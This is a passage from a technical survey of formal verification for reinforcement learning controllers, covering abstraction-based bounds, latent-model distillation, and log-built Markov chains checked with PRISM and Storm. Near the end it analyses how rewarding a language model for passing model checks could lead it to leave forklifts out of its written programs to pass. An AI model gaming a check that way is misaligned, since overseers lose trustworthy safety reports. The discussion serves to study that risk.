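3. For each piece, it applies the equations of motion to ranges instead of single numbers. This gives a box that contains every possible next state, once for the normal action (probability 0.8) and once for the repeated action (0.2).
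4. If a new box contains even one failure state, the whole box counts as a failure.
5. After the required number of steps, PRISM computes the highest probability of reaching a failure box.

The resulting model is an MDP even though the policy is fixed, because its choices represent the unknown position of the real state inside its box. PRISM picks the piece with the highest risk. Bacci and Parker prove that the failure probability from any real state is at most the value computed for its box.

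They completed this for seven time steps. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states and took roughly 50 minutes to analyze, while the cart model had up to about 75,000 and took roughly 30. The output is a map of bounds, because risk varies across starting regions. The bound was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region and close to zero for large parts of the cart's. The software then split the pendulum's riskier starting boxes and recomputed their bounds. After 50 rounds, the model had about 225,000 states and the map showed additional safe areas.

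Seven steps is only 0.14 seconds of balancing at the cart benchmark's standard time step of 0.02 seconds, while the training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps.

### Probabilities that are ranges

If the policy itself is random, splitting a region cannot produce one with a single action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles such policies with an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of one number. The verifier bounds the probability of each action over a region and uses these bounds as the range.

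Suppose a car is 10 to 20 m from an obstacle. Its policy brakes with probability 0.9 at 10 m, and this probability falls steadily to 0.6 at 20 m. In one step, the car travels 12 m if it doesn't brake and 6 m if it does. If the abstraction treats all the starting distances as one region, the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the car doesn't brake, its next distance from the obstacle is between −2 and 8 m. Some of those distances mean a crash, so the abstraction counts the whole range as a crash, and the upper bound on the probability of crashing in one step is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

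The true worst case is 0.16, for a car exactly 12 m away, which brakes with probability 0.84. The bound is too high because it combines the low braking probability at 20 m with a crash that can happen only within 12 m. Splitting the region separates these two situations:

| Distance now | Probability of braking | Distance after not braking | Bound on crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0.6–0.9 | −2 to 8 m | 0.4 |
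| 10–15 m | 0.75–0.9 | −2 to 3 m | 0.25 |
| 15–20 m | 0.6–0.75 | 3 to 8 m | 0 |
| 10–12.5 m | 0.825–0.9 | −2 to 0.5 m | 0.175 |
| 12.5–15 m | 0.75–0.825 | 0.5 to 3 m | 0 |

Two splits lower the highest bound from 0.4 to 0.175. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method splits the regions where the action probabilities vary most, until the variation falls below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold gives tighter bounds but a larger model.

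With more than two outcomes, the solver can't simply use the top of every range, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. It solves

U(X, k) = max Σ p(X′) × U(X′, k − 1)

where U(X, k) is the bound on failing within k steps from region X, the sum covers the possible next regions X′, and the maximum covers all probabilities p that lie within their ranges and add up to 1. If an action could lead to several overlapping regions, the solver also takes the worst of those.

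To find the worst-case probabilities, the solver gives each outcome its minimum probability, then assigns what is left to the most dangerous outcomes first. For example, a car might brake hard with probability 0.5–0.8 and face no later risk of a crash, brake gently with probability 0.1–0.4 and face a later risk of 0.1, or coast with probability 0.05–0.2 and be certain to crash. The minimums add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The solver adds 0.15 of this to coasting, which reaches its maximum of 0.2, and the other 0.2 to gentle braking, which reaches 0.3. The upper bound on the crash probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.23.

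These ranges come from a calculation over every state in a region, so they hold with certainty for the given network and equations. The ranges in Brorholt and colleagues' shields lack that certainty because they come from limited data.

### Why the bounds loosen over time

Each step adds states that the real system cannot reach. If the dynamics rotate a square region of states by 45° at every step without changing its size, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. The verifier passes this larger box to the next step, which rotates and encloses it again. After seven steps the box is about 11 times as wide as the true region and much more likely to touch a failure state.

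The probabilities have a similar problem, because the solver picks the worst point in the region at every step, even if no real trajectory passes through all of those points. If the true risk of failure is 0.02 per step but the ranges allow 0.1, the true probability of failure within seven steps is 0.13 and the bound is 0.52. Within 50 steps, the true probability is 0.64 and the bound is 0.995.

Smaller regions reduce both effects, but their number grows quickly. The cart has four state variables, so halving every range five times turns one box into 32⁴ boxes, or about a million. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) notes that in finite abstractions of random systems, the number of abstract states has to grow with the time horizon because the approximation error accumulates at each step. Marzari and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in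 methods that track the reachable states of a network and its environment. The results become more conservative as the horizon grows, and the splitting needed to prevent this limits the size of system these methods can handle.

The errors of a sound abstraction are safer than those of an estimated model, which can miss a danger completely. A sound abstraction can only overestimate the danger, so it typically fails by giving an upper bound on the probability of danger that is too close to 1 to be useful.

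### Proving safety for unlimited time

A proof can sometimes avoid the growth in error by finding a region that the system never leaves. Bacci and colleagues compute the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If every state reachable at some step lies inside regions the software has already covered, no new states can appear later. If none of those regions contains a bad state, the system is safe forever. The equations can rule out an exit that no run has taken yet, which recorded data can't do.

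Whether the analysis can find such a region depends on the shape it uses. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the agent accelerates or brakes. A rectangle bounds each car's position separately. If the follower is between 100 and 130 m along the road and the leader is always 20 m ahead, the rectangle also includes a follower at 130 m and a leader at 120 m, which is a crash. An octagon can bound the gap between the cars, but it also bounds their positions, which keep increasing, so the analysis never stops finding new states. Bacci and colleagues designed a shape that tracks the gap but not the cars' positions on the road.

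They trained agents with PPO on three problems, with different random seeds and settings, and allowed 300 seconds for each proof:

| Problem | Shape of regions | Agents proved safe | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | Custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
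| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | Custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | Custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Rectangles and octagons failed on every cart-and-pole agent. The method could not prove 17 cruise-control agents safe with noisy sensors, but they may still be safe, since it can also fail because its regions are too coarse or it runs out of time. An engineer also has to design the custom shape for each environment, although one shape then worked for many agents.

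The proofs cover the worst case for any disturbance within fixed limits, without using probabilities. This works for small sensor errors but not for the faulty motors in the 2020 study, because a worst-case analysis would have to allow a fault at every step. A controller that tolerates occasional faults might fail if they were that frequent.

### Telling a loose bound from a dangerous policy

An upper bound of 0.4 on the probability of failure could mean that the policy is dangerous or that the regions are too coarse. A lower bound helps distinguish the two. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) computes both bounds, without a time limit, for systems whose state variables are whole numbers. It groups states by which of a set of conditions hold, such as x + y ≤ 1. When the abstract model contains a likely route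 to failure, a solver checks whether the real policy and environment can follow it. If so, the route counts towards the lower bound. Otherwise, the software adds conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped.

The tests used networks trained with deep Q-learning on puzzles and transport tasks with known transition probabilities. In a task with four blocks, the software took 18 seconds to place one small network's failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41. For a larger network in the same task, it took about two hours to reach a range of 0.17 to 0.19. It finished on 16 of the 32 combinations of task and policy within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. On all four policies in the transport task, it ran out of time or memory with the range still at 0.1 to 1, which gives little information about whether the policy is safe.

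Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of ordinary probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Only one configuration of Storm solved any cases, and it solved just one.

### Training on regions instead of exact states

Much of the effort above goes into finding out what a network does across a region. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes this problem during training. It divides the state space into a grid and gives the network the boundaries of the current cell instead of the exact state, so the network outputs the same action everywhere in a cell. The policy is therefore finite, and one query per cell is enough to determine it completely, however large the network is.

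The physical state remains continuous, so the verifier still needs the equations of motion. In one example, a car has a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02, and the network accelerates to the right. The equations place the next position between 0.11 and 0.39 and the next velocity between 0.015 and 0.025. This region overlaps four grid cells, so the finite model includes a transition to each. Jin and colleagues prove that these transitions include every move the real system can make. An ordinary model checker can then check the finite model for properties such as "the car eventually reaches its destination".

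| System | Property | Abstract states explored | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90° | 1,100 | 2 s | Proved |
| Pendulum, with disturbances | Angle stays within 90° | 10,000 | 16 s | Proved |
| Car on a hill | Reaches its destination | 1.3 million | 1,154 s | Proved |
| Car on a hill, with disturbances | Reaches its destination | 3.9 million | 3,742 s | Proved |
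| Cart and pole | Angle and position stay within limits | 10 million | 14,869 s | No violation found |
| Four cars in a line | No collisions | 10 million | 21,562 s | No violation found |

In the last two cases, the software stopped at a preset limit of 10 million states. Jin and colleagues call these properties partially verified, but the unexplored states could contain a violation. The completed proofs start from narrow regions. For example, the car on the hill starts at rest within 0.0001 of a single position. The method also rejected a property of the pendulum because the model contained transitions that the real pendulum cannot make.

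The trained controllers eventually earned rewards close to those of ordinary ones if the grid was fine enough. Coarser grids reduced the rewards for the cart and the car on the hill but made no difference for the pendulum. An engineer can choose the coarsest grid that still works, but only before training, so the method doesn't help with an agent already trained on exact states.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to random policies. Its method trains the network on cells called decision units, so the network has one exact set of action probabilities for each unit. In the braking example, a policy trained this way might brake with probability 0.8 everywhere between 10 and 15 m. That single value would replace the range of 0.75 to 0.9, and the crash bound would be 0.2 instead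 of 0.25. The method also reuses abstract states when it builds the MDP, which slows the growth of the model. Yang and colleagues found that it gave tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method, and took less time.

In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), Tian, Zhi and colleagues change the form of the policy instead. They trace much of the overestimation to the step that converts a trained network into something easier to verify. Their networks apply a linear formula within each part of the state space, which a verifier can bound more tightly than an ordinary network.

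### Replacing the equations with an approximation

All of these proofs are about the equations, which may not fully capture a real pendulum's friction and motor wear. If engineers know the maximum error in the equations, they can treat it as a disturbance and enlarge each next region to account for it, so that the proof also covers the real machine. They can't extend the proof this way if the maximum error is unknown.

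In *RAVE* (2023), Guo, Lee and colleagues address environments whose transition function is unknown. They note that existing verification methods need a known transition function and a deterministic policy, and they add an approximation for each requirement. In tests on three reinforcement learning tasks, their method kept the agents safe without hurting performance.

Replacing the known equations of motion with an approximate transition function removes the guarantee of containment, which is that for every state in a region and every action, the real next state lies inside the computed next region. The soundness proofs use this guarantee at each step. Without it, the computed region contains the next states that the approximation predicts, but the real next state may lie outside it. The result is still an upper bound on the risk in the approximate environment, but no longer on the risk in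 the real one.

In the braking example, an approximation might predict that a car travels 9 m without braking when it actually travels 12 m. For a car 10 to 20 m away, the predicted next distance is 1 to 11 m. That range includes no crash, so the bound is 0, although the real risk is as high as 0.16. Adding an error margin of 3 m widens the range to between −2 and 14 m, and the bound returns to 0.4. But the margin has to hold for every state in the region, and recorded data show the error only at the recorded states.

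Guo and colleagues prove that their technique guarantees safety at runtime. Such a proof applies to the real environment only if the approximation's error is bounded. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) include such a bound in the method they present in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. They use Gaussian processes to learn the unknown dynamics from recorded inputs and outputs, then build a finite MDP with uncertain transition probabilities that account for the learning error. Containment then holds with a stated level of confidence, as long as the real dynamics are as smooth as the method assumes.

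## Controllers with unknown dynamics: a small model learned together with a simpler policy

Without equations of motion, a transition model has to come from data. The learned simulators in the Atari studies had no finite list of states to give to a model checker. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) run a trained policy in an unknown environment and use its transitions to learn a small, finite MDP, called the latent model, and a simplified copy of the policy that acts on its states. A model checker can then compute the copy's probability of failure. They also derive a bound, which they can estimate from samples, on how far the latent model's behavior is from the real environment's.

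### From four numbers to nine bits

In the cart-and-pole task, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. A neural network, the encoder, turns these four numbers into a nine-bit code, so the latent model has 2⁹ = 512 states. Three of the bits are labels that record whether the cart is too far out, whether the pole leans too far, and whether the episode has ended. The software computes the labels from fixed rules and copies them into the code, so a safe state and an unsafe one can never share a code.

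The encoder learns how to use the other six bits. They allow only 64 combinations, and a regular grid of 64 cells would divide each of the four variables into fewer than three intervals. With a learned code, the boundaries can instead fall where they make the most difference.

The latent transition function gives the probability of each next code after each action. The latent policy, the simplified copy, chooses an action based only on the code. If the real actions are continuous, like the torque on a pendulum, another network maps a few latent actions to real ones.

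The latent policy can run in both the real environment and the latent model. In the real environment, the encoder converts each new state to a code, and the policy picks an action for that code. In the latent model, the latent transition function supplies the next code. The original policy can run only in the real environment because it needs the exact state. It might push left in one state and right in another with the same code, so the code alone doesn't determine its action. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by training on grid cells from the start. Delgrange and colleagues instead train the latent policy to imitate a finished policy, a technique called distillation.

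### Learning from the original policy's transitions

The 2021 method, the variational MDP, is based on a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into codes and then tries to reconstruct the data from them. The networks are trained to reconstruct the real states, actions and rewards, and the latent transition function is trained to predict each next code. Prediction is easiest if every state gets the same code, and without countermeasures the model collapsed in this way after a few training steps. To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues phased in the prediction goal gradually, rewarded the encoder for using many codes, and replayed transitions from rarely used codes more often.

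The method had two other weaknesses. Its training objective used a stand-in for the error that appears in the guarantee, so improving the objective did not necessarily improve the guarantee. It also predicted each bit of the next code independently. Suppose the next state is a goal with probability 0.5 and an unsafe state otherwise. A model with independent bits can get the probability of each label right, but it then predicts a state that is both a goal and unsafe, or one that is neither, with probability 0.25 each.

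This example comes from Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, who redesigned the method to fix all three problems. The new model predicts the bits one after another, each depending on the ones before it. Training repeats these steps:

1. The original policy takes a step in the real environment, and the software records the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The encoder converts the transition to codes.
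3. The latent model predicts its own next code from the same starting code and action.
4. Separately, the latent policy takes a step inside the latent model.
5. The software adjusts the networks so that the predictions in step 3 resemble the real codes from step 2, and the transitions in step 4 resemble those from step 3. It also trains them to reconstruct the original transition.

The first comparison in step 5 trains the latent model to match the environment's behavior, and the second trains the latent policy to imitate the original. Two extra networks estimate the Wasserstein distance between the samples. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far.

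### Bisimulation and the average error

The guarantee relies on bisimulation, a standard definition of when two states behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and if, for every action, they have the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. For a pure safety property, one can ignore the rewards, so two Pac-Man positions that differ only in the remaining dots, which the reduced model leaves out, are bisimilar.

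A learned model will rarely match its environment exactly, so Delgrange and colleagues measure the distance between their states. The distance between two states is the most they differ on any property in a family that includes the discounted probability of reaching a failure. If the distance between a real state and its code is 0.1, the discounted failure probability that a checker computes for the code is within 0.1 of the real one.

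Discounting multiplies the probability of a failure at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this is like assuming that every run has a 1% chance of ending harmlessly at each step, so a failure after several hundred steps hardly counts.

Nobody can compute the distance directly in an unknown environment, but two averages, called local losses, limit it:

L_R = average of | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

L_P = average of D( real next codes from s and a, predicted next codes from φ(s) and a )

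Here φ(s) is the code of state s, R is the real reward and R̄ is the latent model's reward. D is again the total variation distance, the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next codes. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur when the latent policy runs in the real environment. For example, if the predictions are perfect 90% of the time and off by 0.1 otherwise, L_P is 0.01.

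With rewards scaled to lie between −½ and ½, the average distance between a real state and its code satisfies

average distance ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ)

For a pure safety property, L_R drops out and the bound is γL_P/(1 − γ), which is 99 times L_P at γ = 0.99. A transition loss of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.1, which is useful if the acceptable risk is not too small. A loss of 0.01 gives 0.99, which is almost useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The factor is this large because errors add up over roughly 100 steps, as in the limit kε for runs of k steps. Lowering γ to 0.9 would reduce the factor to 9, but the property would then cover only about ten steps.

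Even with a bound of 0.1, the latent model can miss a serious failure. Suppose a robot walks for 1,000 steps in every episode and then falls, while the latent model predicts that it reaches its goal. The model is wrong at one step in 1,000, so L_P is about 0.001. The average error over all the robot's states is about 0.1, which the bound allows. Nearly all the error comes from states shortly before the fall. At the start of an episode, the discounted probability of falling is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Although the robot falls every time, a checker that starts there finds a failure probability of 0 in the latent model, which is very close to the correct discounted value.

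### A weaker bound for rare states

A second bound concerns two real states, s₁ and s₂, that share a code. Any verdict on the code applies to both of them, so they should behave alike. For a pure safety property,

distance between s₁ and s₂ ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ) × ( 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂) )

where ξ(s) is the fraction of time that the latent policy spends in state s. The divisions by ξ(s) are there because an average says little about a state that contributes little to it. If L_P is 0.001 and the agent spends 10% of its time in each state, the bound is 0.099 × 20 = 1.98, which is already useless. For two states with 1% each, a bound of 0.1 would require L_P to be about 0.000005. In a continuous environment, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, and the bound is then infinite.

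This is a problem for safety because a competent policy spends little time near danger. Suppose the robot is at the ledge with a wet side and a dry side for one step in 10,000. The encoder could give both sides the same code and the latent model could omit falls, yet these errors would add at most 0.0001 to L_P. A low average loss is therefore weaker evidence about what happens at the ledge when the policy is better at avoiding it.

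### Losses and failure probabilities on five tasks

Both versions of the method distilled policies for five standard control tasks. CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum are versions of the cart, hill and pendulum problems from the previous section. In Acrobot the agent swings up a two-part arm, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. Deep Q-learning produced the original policies for CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. Soft actor-critic, another model-free algorithm, produced those for Pendulum and LunarLander, which have continuous actions.

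The 2021 latent models had between 9 and 16 bits and between two and five actions. The latent policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and most transition losses ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues describe these losses as upper bounds on the behavioral distance, but their own formula for safety properties multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ).

The 2023 version learned up to ten times faster and also recovered the original performance, sometimes exceeding it. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that giving similar states the same action removes some of the original policy's sensitivity to small changes. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to distill. For each task, the researchers then checked the latent policy with the best combination of reward and low losses. The safety bound in this table is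 99 times the transition loss:

| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Safety bound, γ = 0.99 | Failure probability in the latent model (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

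All five bounds are far above 1, so none of them limits the real failure probability. In MountainCar's latent model, the car always reaches its goal, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a real car that never does. For a bound of 0.1, the transition losses would have to be 130 to 640 times smaller.

The latent models may be much more accurate than the bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues compared the discounted reward that the latent policy earned in the latent model with what it earned in the original environment. The difference was 0.04 in LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 in the other tasks. If the rewards were scaled as the theory requires, the total could range from −50 to 50, so these differences are modest. But they are evidence about typical behavior, and a rare failure might hardly affect the average reward.

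The last column comes from a "time-to-failure" check, which computes the discounted probability that the agent fails before the episode ends. In CartPole, failure means that the cart or the pole reaches an unsafe position. In MountainCar and Acrobot it means not reaching the goal, in LunarLander not landing safely, and in Pendulum ending the episode more than 60° from upright.

Discounting makes some of these numbers lower than the actual risk. A Pendulum episode normally lasts 200 steps, and failure can occur only at the end. If every episode in the latent model ended at exactly step 200, a discounted value of 0.035 would correspond to a failure probability of 0.035/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 26%.

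### Why the transition losses are high

The software estimates L_P by running the latent policy in the real environment and recording, for each transition, the probability that the latent model gave to the code that came next. The estimate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. By the formula in the 2021 paper, about 33,400 transitions are enough for a margin of error of 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, no matter how many states the environment has. But the safety bound multiplies this margin by 99 too, and reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 334 million transitions. The formula also assumes the samples are independent, but consecutive steps of a run are related.

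If the environment is random, the estimate can exceed the true loss. In the earlier example, where an agent reaches its goal with probability 0.7, stays with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1, a perfect model would have a true loss of 0 but an estimated loss of 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46. Delgrange and colleagues therefore expect the true losses to be lower than the measured ones.

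This probably explains little of the loss in the four tasks other than LunarLander. In their standard versions, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and only the starting position is random. The real next code is then certain, so the true loss for a transition is exactly 1 minus the probability the model gave to that code.

A more likely cause, which the 2021 paper also mentions, is that the abstraction merges states. Suppose a cart takes four steps to cross a group of states with the same code, and the code changes only on the fourth step. A latent model that uses only the code can at best reproduce these frequencies, predicting "stay" with probability 0.75 and "leave" with probability 0.25. Its error is 0.25 on three steps and 0.75 on the fourth, for an average of 0.375. That is close to the measured loss for CartPole, although every frequency in the model is right.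 (A model that always predicts "stay" would have a lower loss, 0.25, but its cart would never leave the group.) Smaller groups would reduce the loss but create more states to check.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Marzari and colleagues point out that interpreting any such guarantee requires knowing which aspects of the agent and its environment the abstraction preserves. This abstraction preserves the labels exactly and the transitions approximately, but it does not preserve the original policy.

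A checker's verdict therefore applies to the latent policy, so engineers who want to rely on it have to deploy that policy instead of the one they trained. Even if the two policies earn a similar average reward, they could easily differ in how often they fail. Measuring the losses also requires running the latent policy in the real environment for tens of thousands of steps before anyone knows whether it is safe, which is easy in a simulator but risky on a physical machine.

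The theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent keeps returning to the same set of states in the long run. Simulated tasks meet this condition because they restart after each episode, but a real robot that falls off a ledge may never restart. Delgrange and colleagues note that without ergodicity, the guarantees cover only the states in which the agent eventually settles. If the robot stays where it fell, the guarantees would not cover the path that led there.

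The labels must also be correct, as in the Atari games. The software can copy the labels into the codes only if it can already determine from a real state whether that state is unsafe.

### Training policies on the latent model and combining them

Distillation requires two rounds of training, one for the original policy and one for the copy. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) remove the first round. Their method, WAE-DQN, alternates between improving the latent model and training a policy on the model's codes with deep Q-learning. The checker therefore analyzes the policy that learned the task, rather than a copy that may behave differently.

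They apply it to environments made of rooms. An engineer supplies a map of how the rooms connect, but nobody has to model what happens inside them. In a warehouse, for example, the floor plan is easy to draw and the movements of the forklifts are not. The method has three stages:

1. For each direction, an agent learns a policy that leaves a room on that side while avoiding bad states.
2. A program uses the latent model to compute the discounted probability that each policy succeeds from each entrance.
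3. A planner chooses which exit to aim for in each room, so as to maximize the discounted probability of reaching the final target.

The planner works on a small MDP whose states are the ways of entering a room. When it chooses an exit, the transition probability is the value from the second stage, and the remaining probability leads to failure. Multiplying these values along a route gives the correct discounted result. If the agent crosses two rooms in three steps each, each value is 0.99³ and their product is 0.99⁶, the discount for six steps. The size of this MDP depends on the map, not on what the rooms contain. Its states must record where the agent entered because the best exit may be different for each entrance.

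Delgrange and colleagues also replace the average over all states with a bound for the start of an episode:

error at the start ≤ L_P × (average episode length) / (1 − γ)

The derivation applies the average bound to the reset state. The agent visits this state once per episode, so the share of time it spends there is known and nonzero. The resulting bound multiplies the transition loss by a much larger factor. For episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000, so an error of at most 0.1 requires a transition loss of 0.00001.

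Extending the guarantee from single rooms to the whole map requires more conditions. The agent starts at random places in a room during training but enters through a door under the planner, so it may spend its time in different states. A loss measured in training therefore may not hold under the planner. Delgrange and colleagues prove that low losses in the separate rooms still limit the error of the whole plan, provided that training covers every state the agent visits under the planner. The limit also includes the error in a learned model of how the agent enters each room, and a constant of unspecified size, so the measured losses do not directly give a numerical limit on the plan's error.

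### Predictions in a grid world and in Doom

The first test environment was a grid world with nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells and 11 adversaries that patrol, chase the agent or move at random. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent struggled to learn the whole task, even with extra rewards for partial progress. The second was a map for the video game Doom with eight rooms, where the agent sees the screen and enemies pursue it. In each environment, the researchers trained only four policies, one per direction, and used them in all rooms. They then added rooms or adversaries without retraining:

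| Environment | Rooms | Life points | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world | 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
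| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for Doom are close to the observed values, even with more than twice the initial number of enemies, which is impressive for a finite model of a game with visual input. In the grid world, every prediction is too high, by a factor of about 2 in the first row and more than 40 in the second. The latent model is supposed to predict the discounted value, so these errors matter even though the predictions are below the success rate. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid results consistent with the observations because the predictions lie between the two values.

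Timing may account for much of the error. With a success rate of 70%, the observed value of 0.010 corresponds to runs of roughly 420 steps, while the predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to about 50. The latent model may therefore have predicted fairly accurately whether the agent arrives but greatly underestimated how long it takes.

The measured transition losses were between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom and between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world. Predictions were better in Doom, where the losses were lower, so the losses may be useful for comparing models. But the bounds they give are again too loose to guarantee anything useful. For episodes of 100 steps, the bound at the start would be at least 3,200.

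### A proposal for models that track their own reliability

All of these bounds describe a fixed policy and the states it visits, so the losses need to be measured again if the agent keeps learning or the environment changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static. The paper proposes a research program to improve them but contains no experiments.

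One of its examples is a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a shortcut with a high predicted reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data. That would require error estimates for each region of the environment instead of one average, and the bounds for rare states don't provide them.

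The program also includes deriving rewards automatically from formal specifications, such as "eventually deliver the package and never collide". Another part is to run the verifier during training, so that it can reject a risky policy update or send the agent to collect data where the model is uncertain. A related theory, safe policy improvement, accepts an update only if the new policy is better in every model that fits the data. Delgrange and two colleagues have extended this theory to deep reinforcement learning, but Delgrange says there are still no practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

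In the last part, when the robot enters an unfamiliar area, a language model would write a small PRISM program describing how the area seems to work. A model checker such as Storm would test the program against the specification, and the language model would revise it based on the result. Delgrange also suggests using successful checks as a reward for training the language model.

That reward could encourage the language model to leave forklifts out of the program, which is an easy way to pass, because a checker can confirm that no collision occurs in the written program but not that the program includes all the forklifts. The language model would need a separate penalty for programs that disagree with what the robot observes, but that penalty would not apply to omitting a forklift the robot has not yet encountered.

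## Navigation and insulin dosing: a graph built from logged trajectories

Learning a latent model takes several neural networks and tens of thousands of new steps in the environment. A simpler approach reuses a log of earlier runs, groups similar states, and counts how often the agent moved from one group to another. The counts form a Markov chain small enough for a person to read and for Storm to check. A hybrid method from June 2025 does this for two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task, then searches for failures that may be missing from the log.

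### From a log to a readable graph

The graph comes from a technique called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), which McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CAPS* to explain agents to people without technical training. It adapts an algorithm by Topin and Veloso (2019), who turned observed transitions into Markov chains of abstract states in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. CAPS works as follows:

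1. The software records up to 500 steps of the agent's runs. Each record includes the state, the action, the next state and the agent's estimate of the state's value.
2. A clustering program scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. Regions where real points dominate become clusters, and each cluster becomes a node.
3. The software chooses how finely to split the tree. Small clusters reproduce the agent's values and actions more accurately, but each extra node adds a penalty because people find large graphs hard to read.
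4. The software estimates the probability of moving from cluster c to cluster c′ as P(c, c′) = (logged steps from c that end in c′) / (all logged steps from c).
5. It describes each node with phrases supplied by the user, such as "moving left quickly", and keeps the phrases that apply to a large enough share of the node's states.

McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs on 120 online workers, using the task in which a car must climb a hill. With a CAPS graph, 70% of the workers identified both the car's current node and its next action, compared with 16% for the next best type of graph.

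A graph that explains an agent well can still be a poor model for verification. If 500 steps are spread evenly over 20 nodes, each node has 25. A transition with a probability of 0.05 then has a 28% chance of never appearing in those 25 steps. The phrases also come after the clustering, so safe and unsafe states can share a node. The encoder of Delgrange and colleagues rules this out.

The counts also depend on which controller produced the log. *Recovery RL* (2020), the source of the two navigation tasks, used 8,000 logged transitions for Navigation2 and 10,000 for Maze, from a controller that deliberately steered into the nearest obstacle. Of these, 778 and 1,163, respectively, contained violations. Such data can train a network to recognize danger, but a graph built from them would reflect that controller's behavior. To check a trained agent, an engineer needs a log of that agent's own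 behavior.

### Risk labels and the Storm check

The hybrid method adds a risk estimate to each node. A neural network called the risk critic estimates the discounted total of safety costs that will follow if the agent takes a given action and then keeps to its policy. Its training resembles Q-learning, with costs in place of rewards and the agent's own next action in place of the best one. If a node's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the software labels the node unsafe. Storm then checks a property of this form:

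`P>=0.95 [ !"unsafe" U "goal" ]`

It requires the agent to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95 without first entering an unsafe node. An agent that stays safe but too often stops short of the goal also violates it.

A node is "unsafe" here if the critic predicts harm, so Storm measures the probability of reaching such a node, not the probability of harm itself. Suppose the critic's scores are correct collision probabilities and the threshold is 0.3. If one run in ten enters a node with a risk of 0.4, Storm counts all of those runs as failures, although only 4% of all runs collide there. If every run instead passes through a node with a risk of 0.2, Storm counts no failures from that node because its risk is below the threshold.

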